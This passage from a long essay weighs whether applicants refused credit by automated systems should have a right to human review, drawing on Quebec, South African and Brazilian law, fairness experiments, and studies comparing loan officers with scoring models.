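In Quebec, a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated means must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. The business must also let the person "submit observations to a member of the personnel" who can review the decision. These rules took effect in September 2023.

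Quebec's law lets Ana write to a person who can change the result, but it doesn't expressly require that person to reconsider or even reply. A court would probably expect some real consideration, since the employee's power to review would otherwise mean little. By contrast, Regulation B, the American rule on misleading credit histories, requires the lender to consider Ana's information but doesn't require a person to do it. Banks might argue that Canada's federal privacy law governs them instead of Quebec's. Quebec's rule would then apply mainly to other lenders, such as Ana's finance company.

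South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that are based solely on an automated profile, explicitly including a profile of creditworthiness, and that have legal consequences for a person or substantially affect them. A lender can make such a decision in connection with a contract if it grants the person's request or takes appropriate measures to protect their interests. Those measures must let the person make representations and give them enough information about the logic of the processing to do so properly.

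In practice, the lender can automate approvals freely but must let refused applicants make representations. This is sensible because approved applicants have no reason to appeal. The South African law also explicitly linked explanation and challenge years before the CJEU did. But the law doesn't require a person to read the representations, so a lender could have software process Ana's letter and argue that she had had her opportunity.

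Brazil considered guaranteeing human review and decided against it. Its general data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by software, including decisions about their credit profile. In December 2018, before the law took effect, a presidential decree removed the words "by a natural person". Congress tried to restore human review in 2019 with a softer requirement, which the data protection authority could have adjusted to a company's size and the volume of data it handled.

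President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that clause, and Congress failed to override him. The government argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups. It also warned of harm to credit risk analysis, which could affect inflation and monetary policy. Reviews on request seem very unlikely to affect inflation, given how few refused borrowers seem to ask for them elsewhere. The concern about start-ups was more reasonable, but the vetoed clause had already allowed for it.

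Brazilians can still request a review and ask for the criteria behind a decision, though lenders can withhold trade secrets. But the lender can use software for the review, and might just run the same model again.

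## What are the arguments for and against a right to a human decision?

Brazil's government and Congress disagreed about whether a person must review an automated refusal or software could do it, and legal scholars and philosophers disagree too. Several of their arguments for a human reviewer support something slightly different, such as a chance to add evidence, and some of the arguments against would leave Ana with no remedy.

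### Every case on its own merits

The best-known argument for human review appeals to individual justice. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a version that runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases.
2. A scoring model can only generalise from earlier cases.
3. A person can do more than that.
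4. A just decision therefore needs human judgement.

The designers of a scorecard can't anticipate every difference between two people with the same score. They might think of illness and divorce, but not of a bank freezing the wrong customer's account.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who defended decision-making by general rules in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), would reject the third step because people generalise too. An analyst who decides from Ana's hospital bills that she is a better risk must believe that people usually recover from this kind of trouble. Otherwise, the bills would have no bearing on the loan. The 7% default rate for people like Ana is also a statistic about a group, though a smaller one than everyone who scores 618.

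Schauer seems right about this, but part of the argument still holds. An analyst can choose which generalisation to apply after seeing the facts, while the designers of a scorecard have to choose beforehand. Ana therefore has a good reason to want a decision-maker who can respond to facts nobody expected, but it doesn't follow that only a person could do so.

General rules also treat people with the same record the same way and leave less room for favouritism. An analyst who is free to consider Ana's illness could also be swayed by her accent, which could bring back the discrimination that Congress passed ECOA to stop.

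Individual justice also matters less in lending than in some other fields, because a lender mostly wants to know whether an applicant like Ana will repay. A judge has to decide what an offender deserves, and the behaviour of other offenders may be irrelevant to that decision.

### A right to be the exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from a fact about statistics. If a modeller adds one more person to the data, the resulting rule may change completely, and so may the set of people it fits badly. A lender therefore shouldn't presume that its rule suits a particular applicant when the risk of harm is high. It should consider three factors:

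- Individualization, or how far the rule takes account of this particular person.
- Uncertainty about the prediction.
- The harm that a wrong decision could do.

Ana wouldn't have to prove that the model was wrong about her, and the lender could go on using it for everyone else.

One might object that Ana's true risk could as easily be higher than 12% as lower. Suppose that half the people who score 618 have a default rate of 7% and the other half have a rate of 17%. The average is still 12%, so the lender still expects to lose $288 on each loan. Not knowing which half Ana belongs to gives the lender no reason to approve her.

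It does give the lender a reason to find out. A perfect reviewer would approve the first kind and refuse the second. If the two kinds were equally common, a two-hour review would just about pay for itself. If only one person in ten was like Ana, as in the original example, even a half-hour review would not pay for itself.

This argument supports a duty to review some applications more closely, not a duty to lend. Because harm to the applicant counts as well as profit, it could also justify a review that costs the lender money. But software can identify the applicants whose predictions are least certain, so that first step doesn't need a person.

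### A right to argue back

Regulators can test whether a model works on average, but they can't know that Ana was in hospital, which is one reason to let her challenge the decision herself. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) note that US proposals focus largely on regulating AI systems as a whole and before anyone uses them, and propose adding an individual right to contest decisions. This right would be modelled on due process, the principle that a government must give people a fair chance to challenge what it does to them.

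One objection to the right is that Ana's lender isn't a government, and she can apply elsewhere. But many other lenders will see the same two late payments, which weakens the objection. Congress has also required private lenders to explain their refusals since 1976, so requiring them to consider an applicant's response would be a small further step.

A more serious objection is that wealthy people could use the right to overturn correct decisions. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers gave in, the appeals would increase the number of wrong grades.

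The same could happen in lending. The lender in the earlier example refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them mistakenly. Suppose its reviewers overturn 60% of the mistaken refusals they see and 20% of the sound ones.

| Who appeals | Mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20% of people with good cases, 1% of the others | 60 | 19 |
| 5% of both groups | 15 | 95 |

With these reviewers, appeals reduce the number of mistakes only if refused applicants with good cases are more than about six times as likely to appeal as the others. Good refusal letters would help, because applicants who understand the reason can judge whether they can answer it. Asking for documents would also help, though it would deter some people who have good cases but no energy for paperwork.

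A good refusal letter may not be enough for everyone. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of applicants for public services in the US and India, found that people needed an explanation to contest a refusal but often couldn't act on it. Some were afraid to complain, and others had no access to legal knowledge. The study also casts doubt on the assumption that adding a human reviewer makes a process accountable. Borrowers who are short of money, time or confidence may have similar trouble, and they are more likely than most people to have been refused credit.

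### Was it Ana's fault?

Another argument for human review is that people shouldn't get worse terms because of bad luck. A credit score counts a late payment the same way whether bad luck or carelessness caused it, so a person should find out which it was before a lender uses the score against an applicant.

In *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), the sociologist Barbara Kiviat found this kind of reasoning among US policymakers who resisted the use of credit scores in car insurance. According to a summary in The Society Pages, a sociology site, policymakers tried to work out whether people were responsible for the behaviour behind a bad score. They objected when the score didn't match their own ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because they found the scores mysterious or confusing. They therefore wanted exceptions for events such as the death of a spouse or child.

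But two applicants can be equally to blame for their late payments and still differ in their risk of default. Suppose Ben also scores 618 after paying late twice, but his illness is permanent, he can now work only part-time, and people in his position default 20% of the time. He is no more to blame than Ana, but his lender would expect to lose $1,080 on the loan, and Ben would risk defaulting on a debt he couldn't afford.

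Someone who cares mainly about bad luck could answer that society should share the cost of Ben's illness. Perhaps it should, but that supports sick pay or a public loan guarantee better than it supports making one car lender take the loss. Ana's case is easier because she is both blameless and, on the invented figures, a good risk.

Kiviat's study shows what policymakers found unfair, but it doesn't establish that they were right. Many other Americans seem to think similarly. In a nationally representative survey reported in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, Kiviat asked people how fair it was for car insurers and lenders to use information ranging from credit scores to web browsing history. Respondents drew strong moral distinctions between kinds of data even when told that the data predicted insurance claims or loan defaults. So a lender that defends its model as accurate may not be answering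 the public's complaint.

This argument doesn't clearly support requiring a person either. Once lawmakers have listed the misfortunes that count, as they have in insurance, software could check for a hospital bill with the right dates. A person would be more useful for judging misfortunes that aren't on the list.

### A better machine instead of a person

Huq has considered possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each of them wanting, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq wrote mainly about decisions by governments, but the alternative, a right to a better decision from either a human or a machine, applies just as well to lending:

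1. People subject to a decision mainly need it to be accurate.
2. Human reviewers make mistakes, and may add more than they remove.
3. An organisation can test and improve a machine for everyone at once.
4. People should therefore have a right to a well-calibrated machine and not to a human decision.

The third step is the most attractive. If Ana's lender found a way to record temporary illness in its model, the change would help everyone like her, including people who would never have appealed. According to Psyche, Huq thinks a review system should look at the tool's overall performance and capacity for improvement, not only at individual cases.

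Calibration, however, is a weak standard. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 12% of the people it rates at a 12% risk of default do default. Ana's lender already has a model like that, so Huq's right would give her nothing. A model that rated every applicant at the average risk would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for deciding whom to approve.

To help Ana, the right would also have to require lenders to use relevant facts that they could get at a reasonable cost. She could then argue that her lender must take the hospital stay into account. That would bring Huq's view much closer to that of the supporters of human review, though they would still disagree about whether a person or a machine should consider such facts.

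Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to leaving such decisions to machines at all. They argue that human lives are more complex than the weather, and that automated decisions often give too much weight to whatever is easy to count. They also argue that decisions about people raise emotional and moral questions that algorithms aren't ready to handle and might never be. But they add that people often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output. If both criticisms are correct, putting an analyst at the end of an automated process could combine the faults of human and automated decisions.

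### Who pays for the reviews?

Opponents can argue that a right to human evaluation for refused applicants makes the lender's other borrowers pay for it, though they had no say in it. Reviews take staff time, reviewers will sometimes approve people who then default, and lenders have to recover these costs.

The size of the charge depends on how many people ask. The car lender in the earlier example receives 10,000 applications and approves 7,100 of them. Suppose 145 people ask for a two-hour review and the reviewers wrongly approve 30 whose true risk is 12%. Ignoring the profit on correct approvals, the cost is:

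145 × $100 + 30 × $288 = $23,140

That comes to $3.26 per approved borrower, which hardly matters on a $12,000 loan. If ten times as many people asked and the reviewers wrongly approved ten times as many, the figure would be $32.59.

But the lender might not spread the cost equally. If it recovered the larger sum only from its 700 riskiest borrowers, each would pay about $331. Their scores were just good enough, and many of them are probably no better off than Ana. On a small loan or a store card, even a few dollars could affect whether the lender offers credit at all.

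Current practice also places burdens on people who didn't choose them. *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, an article in an NYU law journal, argues that even perfectly accurate scores push more and more risk onto economically vulnerable borrowers when lenders use them to set prices. A review right that spread a little of this risk more widely might be fair. But the article also casts doubt on the idea that broader access to credit reduces inequality, and says it may increase it. A kind reviewer's mistaken approval can hurt the borrower as well as the lender and its other customers, because the borrower may end up with a repossessed car and a much lower score.

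### What do applicants want?

An experiment suggests that people care a great deal about having a person involved. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems differed in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified people, and what rights applicants had.

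| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| AI suggests and a person decides, compared with AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those who pass, compared with AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews rejections | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a person from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
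| Someone independent checks for bias | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

Human involvement therefore mattered about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections.

It is less clear why people value appeals. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have wanted them more when the system made more mistakes. An appeal that fixes half of all wrongful rejections rescues 5 qualified applicants in 100 when the error rate is 10%, and 15 in 100 when it is 30%. But how much respondents valued an appeal barely changed, and the results rule out a shift of more than three percentage points. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake. Alternatively, respondents may have expected an employer with a bad system to run bad appeals too, since the experiment didn't tell them how well the appeals worked.

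Under the system in the table's second row, the AI rejects some applicants before anyone reads their applications, so the human decision-maker does nothing for them. Respondents still liked this system almost as much as one in which a person made every decision. Some of them may have been responding to the mere mention of a human.

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) supports the same conclusion. It found that people rated algorithms' assessments as less fair than identical ones by humans. This is a problem for basing a legal right on such preferences, because a lender could make its refusals feel fairer by putting an employee's name on them, without changing any of the decisions.

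People do have more specific complaints about automation. In three experiments reported in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), participants worried about arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) found through interviews and discussions in four countries that people saw automated decisions as less flexible and compassionate than human ones.

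Other research finds much less hostility to algorithms. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) assigned people a human or an algorithm as their decision-maker in several everyday situations and let them switch. According to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, participants chose the algorithm 52.2% of the time, and practical advantages strongly affected the choice. Someone who needs a car loan quickly may prefer a fast model to a slow analyst, but that preference may change if the application is refused.

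The two results are compatible because the job seekers could have both AI and a person, while the consumers had to pick one. A right to review after an automated refusal also gives people both, which may explain why it appeals even to people who don't mind a computer making the first decision.

### A new person or new evidence?

A human review usually gives the applicant two things at once, a different decision-maker and a chance to add facts. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, managed to separate them. They told 267 people about Kim, an invented applicant whom a bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. They then varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked the cases in which the software was unsure, and what kind of appeal was available:

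- Some participants read that Kim couldn't appeal.
- Others read that Kim could object and send new information, and that whoever or whatever made the first decision would look again.
- The rest read that a different person would make a completely new decision using only the original information.

Participants thought the procedure was clearly fairer with either kind of appeal than with none, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds. The appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in fairness ratings that the other factors didn't explain. Having an employee check doubtful cases made no detectable difference, and the evidence for no effect was about seven times as strong as the evidence for some effect. Participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

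People rated a second look with new evidence about as highly as a new human decision, even when software did the second look, but they rated neither well. On a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings of how much say Kim had rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 with new evidence and −0.65 with a new human decision.

One sign that the human mattered in particular was that participants thought an appeal to a new person more ethical than one that returned to the original decision-maker. But Yurrita and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and ran many others like it, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In written comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, while 47 praised the speed of automation and 39 thought it reduced human bias.

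Neither appeal would help Ana much, because she needs both new evidence and a decision-maker that can use it. The experiment didn't test that combination, which Colorado's law comes close to providing.

Wang and colleagues report that, in a 2022 experiment by Lyons and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who the reviewer was. They may still have cared who it was. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people generally prefer human reviewers because they want control and think a human will be easier to influence. People with a stronger desire for control over their lives showed a stronger preference for human review, and they valued contact with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and make sure the reviewer understood.

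Human review appeals to applicants like Ana because a true story about a hospital stay can influence the reviewer. But an applicant who invented a hospital stay could influence the reviewer too, so from the lender's point of view, the reviewer's openness to persuasion is also the main risk of human review.

Newer evidence is somewhat more favorable to human involvement in the first decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that used software to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person working with the software was more able and more benevolent than software alone. Those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also rated the process as fairer. These findings may not apply to lending, though, because the city was enforcing its rules, and a landlord can't switch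 to another city government as a credit applicant can try another bank.

### Could a model read Ana's letter?

Suppose Ana's lender adds a language model that reads letters and hospital bills, asks follow-up questions and adjusts the estimated risk. This would address some of the arguments for a human decision better than others.

| Argument | Would the model satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Individual justice | Not for Binns, who thinks only human judgement can serve it. Largely, for someone who only wants a decision-maker that can handle unexpected facts |
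| The right to be an exception | Yes, if the lender also considers uncertainty and harm |
| The right to contest | Partly. Ana could present her case and get reasons, but might still want someone to answer for the decision |
| Responsibility for misfortune | Yes, once people have decided which misfortunes count |
| The right to a better decision | Yes, if the model makes decisions more accurate |
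| General rules | Partly. It would treat similar letters more consistently than a team of analysts, but less predictably than a scorecard |
| Cost to other borrowers | Partly. It would save staff time but not prevent losses from mistaken approvals |

Such a model could also read something from every applicant before the first decision, which would help people who are too busy or frightened to appeal. Under Colorado's rules, it could help with that first decision but not with the review.

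*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an earlier paper by Lyons and colleagues, examined public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and asked whether their focus on human review amounted to "humanity-fetishism". Few of the submissions considered whether procedures designed to catch human errors would work on algorithmic ones. But the paper also predicted that automated reviews would attract the same complaints about dignity and individual justice as the original decisions. This seems likely, because someone who feels that a computer has reduced them to a percentage may feel the same way about a second computer's review, even if it changes the percentage.

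An applicant might reasonably want another person to understand what happened to her, whatever the result. A two-hour review with a phone call might give her that, but a six-minute review of her file without any contact probably wouldn't, and it is then hard to say what she gains from the analyst being human.

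## Do people with extra information predict repayment better than models?

Whether an analyst's review gets Ana a loan she can repay depends on how accurately the analyst judges her risk. The evidence on whether people do this better than models is mixed. Lenders' staff have sometimes improved on a model's predictions when they could adjust its result, mainly when they had information about the borrower that wasn't in the model. But in a large experiment on US car loans, underwriters who made the whole decision themselves did worse than software. Much of the other research covers business loans or online loans between strangers, so it is only a rough guide to Ana's case.

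### How accurate would Ana's reviewer have to be?

Suppose everyone who asks Ana's lender for a review scores 618 and blames illness for their late payments. Half of them have recovered, as Ana has, and default 7% of the time. The other half are still ill or invented the illness, and default 17% of the time. The reviewer reads each file and approves only the applicants who seem to have recovered.

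If the reviewer sorts 80% of each kind correctly, 100 requests lead to 50 approvals: 40 of the 50 good risks and 10 of the 50 bad ones. The approved group's default rate is

(40 × 7% + 10 × 17%) ÷ 50 = 9%

and the lender earns 900 − 9,900 × 0.09, or $9 a loan, before it pays the reviewer. At 70% accuracy, the reviewer approves 35 good risks and 15 bad ones. The group then defaults 10% of the time and the lender loses $90 a loan.

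A half-hour review costs $25. Because the reviewer approves half of the requests, that adds $50 to the cost of each loan.

| Applicants sorted correctly | Default rate of those approved | Profit per loan before review costs | Profit per loan after half-hour reviews |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 7% | $207 | $157 |
| 90% | 8% | $108 | $58 |
| 80% | 9% | $9 | −$41 |
| 70% | 10% | −$90 | −$140 |

The lender breaks even at an accuracy of about 79% if reviews are free, 84% if they take half an hour, and 99% if they take two hours.

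The kind of mistakes a reviewer makes matters as well as the number. Suppose a strict reviewer insists on hospital bills and payslips, and approves only half of the good risks but just 5% of the bad ones. This reviewer is right about 72.5% of applicants, fewer than the reviewer in the first example, yet only 7.9% of the approved group defaults and the lender earns $117 a loan, enough to pay for half-hour reviews. However, people like Ana who can't produce the papers are refused.

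### Underwriters against software in car lending

The strongest evidence comes from car loans like Ana's. In 2013 a large US car lender introduced software that could replace its underwriters, and for several years it randomly assigned each application to the software or an underwriter. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the results. Jansen and colleagues told a Federal Reserve conference in 2021 that the experiment covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 car dealerships and produced some 140,000 loans.

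The software's loans made 10.2% more profit and were 6.8% less likely to default. That is a drop of 1.6 percentage points from a default rate of about 23.5%, so these borrowers were much riskier than Ana. The software also charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest, which helps explain the higher profit but not the lower default rate, since higher interest makes loans, if anything, harder to repay.

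*Rise of the Machines* found that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results worsened, while the software's stayed fairly steady. This conflicts with the usual argument for human review, that people are most useful in difficult cases.

The underwriters may also have had the wrong motives. They were bidding against other lenders for each loan, and the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for risky borrowers. The underwriters approved an unusual number of risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still offer an attractive rate. In this range, the software's loans had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years.

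The underwriters worked mostly from the same kind of data as the software, such as credit scores, income and details of the car, though dealers sometimes told them more. They also made first decisions about all kinds of applicants. The experiment is therefore good evidence against replacing the model Ana's lender uses with an analyst, but weaker evidence against giving an analyst both the model's result and her hospital bills.

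People may have an advantage when the economy changes suddenly. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied US car lenders that automate many more decisions above certain credit scores than below them. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are nearly identical, so a difference in their default rates probably reflects whether the decision was automated. Khoei found no significant difference before the Covid-19 pandemic, but after it began, automated loans defaulted more often than loans that people approved.

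The underwriters seem to have done better by becoming more cautious. They made smaller and shorter loans and lent less relative to each car's value, while lending by the models changed little. Khoei suggests that the underwriters also allowed for likely layoffs and for credit scores that were misleadingly high because lenders had let borrowers postpone payments. The thresholds were at fairly high scores, but a separate comparison of whole lenders found the same pattern, concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low scores. An analyst who tightens standards after bad news protects the lender but would not have helped Ana.

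### Can people improve on a model's recommendation?

Under a right to review, the model would usually decide first and a person would then reconsider the result. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a field experiment that comes closer to this arrangement. It concerned trade credit, where suppliers let business customers pay later.

The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others continued to see only the recommendation.

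Over the next two months, the share of credit that became newly late fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the rest. The suppliers with the slider kept their total lending about the same but moved it between customers, making many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. The increases matter for someone in Ana's position because they suggest that people can find customers whom a model undervalues.

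But the gains came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For listed companies, and for private companies with an online presence, the suppliers' judgement made no measurable difference. When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider had worse payment results, perhaps because they accepted more risk to win sales.

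"Late" in this study meant up to 30 days overdue, which is far less serious than defaulting on a car loan, and two months is a short time. Costello and colleagues did not register their comparisons between types of customer in advance, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. It is also unclear what the suppliers knew. Sutherland points out in *Technology is changing lending* that they made their largest extra adjustments for newer customers, not for those they'd already had time to get to know. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers carefully, and that the model has fewer of their past transactions to learn from. If they are right, a supplier with a new customer is in much the same position as an analyst with Ana's documents.

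*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses whose process is even more like Colorado's review. The lender's AI model assesses each applicant using more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

The company had relied on its model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought loan officers back because regulators had capped interest rates, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model was refusing too many applicants. The model would have refused 61% of the loans the officers approved in 2024.

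On average, the officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, which would be $60 on a loan the size of Ana's. The median effect was almost zero, and the officers did better than the model's recommendation in 52% of cases. These figures partly depend on assumptions, because nobody can observe what the company would have earned by following the model.

The value officers added varied widely between decisions. They added more when their notes contained facts the model could not easily use, such as help from the applicant's family or an explanation for a past lawsuit. This was especially true when they overrode a refusal. They did worse when they had personal ties to the applicant, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and in the half-hour before dinner. Tiredness and complicated files explained nearly four times as much of the variation as the extra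 information did.

This is probably the most encouraging result for Ana, because explaining an old lawsuit is quite similar to explaining two late payments. It also suggests that lenders need to take care in how they organise reviews, since an analyst with a long queue of files may not make good use of a good letter.

Instructions to reviewers may improve their accuracy. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's advice instead of accepting it automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This supports Colorado's rule that reviewers must not default to the system's output.

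### The crowd that beat the credit score

Research on Prosper, a US website where individuals lent to strangers, is often cited as evidence that people can detect signs of creditworthiness that a credit score misses. Borrowers posted a request with some financial data, an explanation of why they needed the money and sometimes a photograph. Lenders bid to fund part of the loan, and the bidding set the interest rate. Lenders could see each borrower's broad credit category but not the exact score.

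Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016), in *Screening Peers Softly*, obtained the exact scores and repayment records of 17,212 loans requested between February 2007 and October 2008. They treated the interest rate as the crowd's estimate of risk and measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

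| Method of predicting default | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Exact credit score | 0.63 |
| Interest rate set by the crowd | 0.68 |
| Statistical model using all the standard financial data | 0.71 |
| The same model with coded facts about the request, such as its length | 0.71 |

The crowd of lenders improved on guessing by 45% more than the credit score did. But the lenders also had data on income, employment and debts, so their advantage didn't come only from reading borrowers' stories. A model with the same kind of data, plus the exact score, predicted repayment better than the lenders, but it had an unfair advantage because Iyer and colleagues built it with repayment records from the same period as the loans it was predicting. When the researchers built it on earlier loans and tested it on later ones, the gap was smaller, but the lenders still did worse.

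Information outside the standard data seemed to matter more for borrowers with weak credit, but the crowd's predictions were also furthest behind the model's for those borrowers. The most useful extra fact was a number rather than a story, namely the highest interest rate the borrower was willing to pay.

On the same scale, a reviewer who correctly sorts 80% of the illness claims at Ana's lender has an AUC of only about 0.57. One who sorted them all correctly would reach only 0.62, because most people in the riskier half repay. These figures look low because everyone in the group has the same score, so the score can't help tell them apart. The Prosper lenders beat the exact score within every credit category, so people can find some differences between borrowers with similar scores. But the typical Prosper loan had 60 lenders, whose individual mistakes could cancel out, while Ana would have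 only one analyst.

### When staff want to approve

A reviewer can have good information and still misuse it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studied almost 250,000 consumer loan applications at a lender whose rating used only hard data. The loan officers had no discretion over the result, but they entered the data, and their pay depended on how much they lent.

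The officers manipulated the ratings. In an earlier draft, Berg and colleagues describe how the officers re-entered an application with different figures until it passed the cutoff. Some of the changes could have been honest corrections, but loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that many were not.

This matters for reconsideration as well as independent determination. If Ana's lender forbids staff to override the model but lets them update her file, an employee who feels sorry for her could raise her stated income a little and run the model again. The lender would record this as a routine correction instead of an override, and would find it harder to learn whether its reviewers had good judgement.

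How loan officers are paid can quickly change their lending decisions. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a company that moved some loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on loan volume. Those officers approved 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

Colorado's rules guard mainly against managers pressing reviewers to uphold refusals. A lender should also avoid rewarding approvals. In July 2024, the Chinese company began explicitly judging its officers on how many of their loans defaulted as well as on how many they made. Chen and colleagues found that the officers then made better use of their extra information and that most of the conflicts of interest did less harm. Tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the new policy required harder thinking.

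### Do good stories come from good borrowers?

Ana would probably write a letter, so it matters whether readers can tell a letter that predicts repayment from one that is merely persuasive. Lenders on Prosper often couldn't. In *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, Herzenstein and colleagues looked at how borrowers described themselves, for instance as trustworthy or hardworking. Borrowers who made more of these claims were more likely to get the money and less likely to repay it.

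*How accounts shape lending decisions through fostering perceived trustworthiness* used data from a peer lending site and a laboratory experiment to study how borrowers' explanations of past trouble affect lending. Lenders were more willing to lend to people who explained a problem, whether they acknowledged or denied responsibility for it, because the explanations made them seem trustworthy. But two years later, the persuasive explanations had not led to better repayment.

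Ana's letter would explain her hospital stay and acknowledge that she paid late, which is one of the two combinations that persuaded lenders. An analyst who finds it convincing should therefore be a little suspicious of that reaction. But the peer lenders couldn't check what borrowers wrote, whereas Ana can send bills and payslips. So these studies support asking for documents more than ignoring letters.

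The wording of a loan request can still help to predict default. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) used text-mining software on more than 120,000 Prosper requests, of which 19,446 led to loans, according to the University of Delaware. It found that the wording helped to predict who would repay even after accounting for financial and demographic data. The gain was useful but small, roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in AUC, according to *NLP and Text Data in Credit*, an online textbook chapter.

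*Predictors of Default* quotes a popular account of this research by the writer Seth Stephens-Davidowitz. In his account, the least reliable borrowers used phrases such as "God", "promise", "will pay", "thank you" and "hospital", one of which would count against Ana. The most reliable borrowers used phrases such as "lower interest rate" and "after-tax".

A model trained on such text might therefore raise Ana's estimated risk because she mentioned her hospital stay. The higher estimate could be accurate for the average person who writes "hospital", a group that includes people with permanent illnesses and unpaid medical debts. But Ana would again get the average risk of a group to which she only partly belongs. Her recovered income distinguishes her from the others, and a model that only counts words would not account for it.

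An applicant's wording would also predict repayment less well if applicants learned which words count against them. If lenders were known to mark people down for writing "promise", coaching websites would soon tell applicants to write "after-tax" instead.

### Language models and bank records

Language models can use the meaning of a letter instead of relying on single words. Whether this improves their predictions depends on the text and what else the lender knows. In *The value of text for small business default prediction*, researchers used BERT, an early language model, to analyse loan officers' written assessments of small firms. The text alone predicted default surprisingly well, but adding it to the usual financial data did not improve the predictions. The officers may have been describing what the financial data already showed.

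Later work is more positive. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) compares loan assessments written by people with versions refined by ChatGPT. In a 2024 draft of the study, adding text to the conventional data significantly improved predictions of default, and ChatGPT's text helped more than the human text. ChatGPT's analysis of the borrower's past late payments was the most influential factor. Ana also needs her late payments interpreted, not just counted. But the texts in the study were assessments prepared for a lender, not pleas from applicants who wanted a particular answer.

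General-purpose models predict less well when asked without further preparation. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a GPT model to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict its own repayment, then checked the answers against real loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. With this simple prompt, GPT did worse than ordinary machine-learning models on all three measures. The researchers also tried more elaborate prompts, including panels of imaginary experts. The test used figures from loan files turned into text, so it reveals little about how well such a model would judge hospital bills.

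Bank transactions might make Ana's letter unnecessary. Her account would show her wages stopping, a payment to a hospital, and her wages starting again, which would be harder to invent than a story. Financial companies are now training large models on such records. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, describes one called PRAGMA, which was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers. Its developers have adapted it for credit scoring, among other tasks.

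Larger models don't always predict better. PRAGMA brought a modest improvement in predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the following month, and a model a hundred times larger did hardly any better. Predicting who will recover from an illness is a different task and may be harder, since the model needs enough examples of people whose pay stopped and then resumed.

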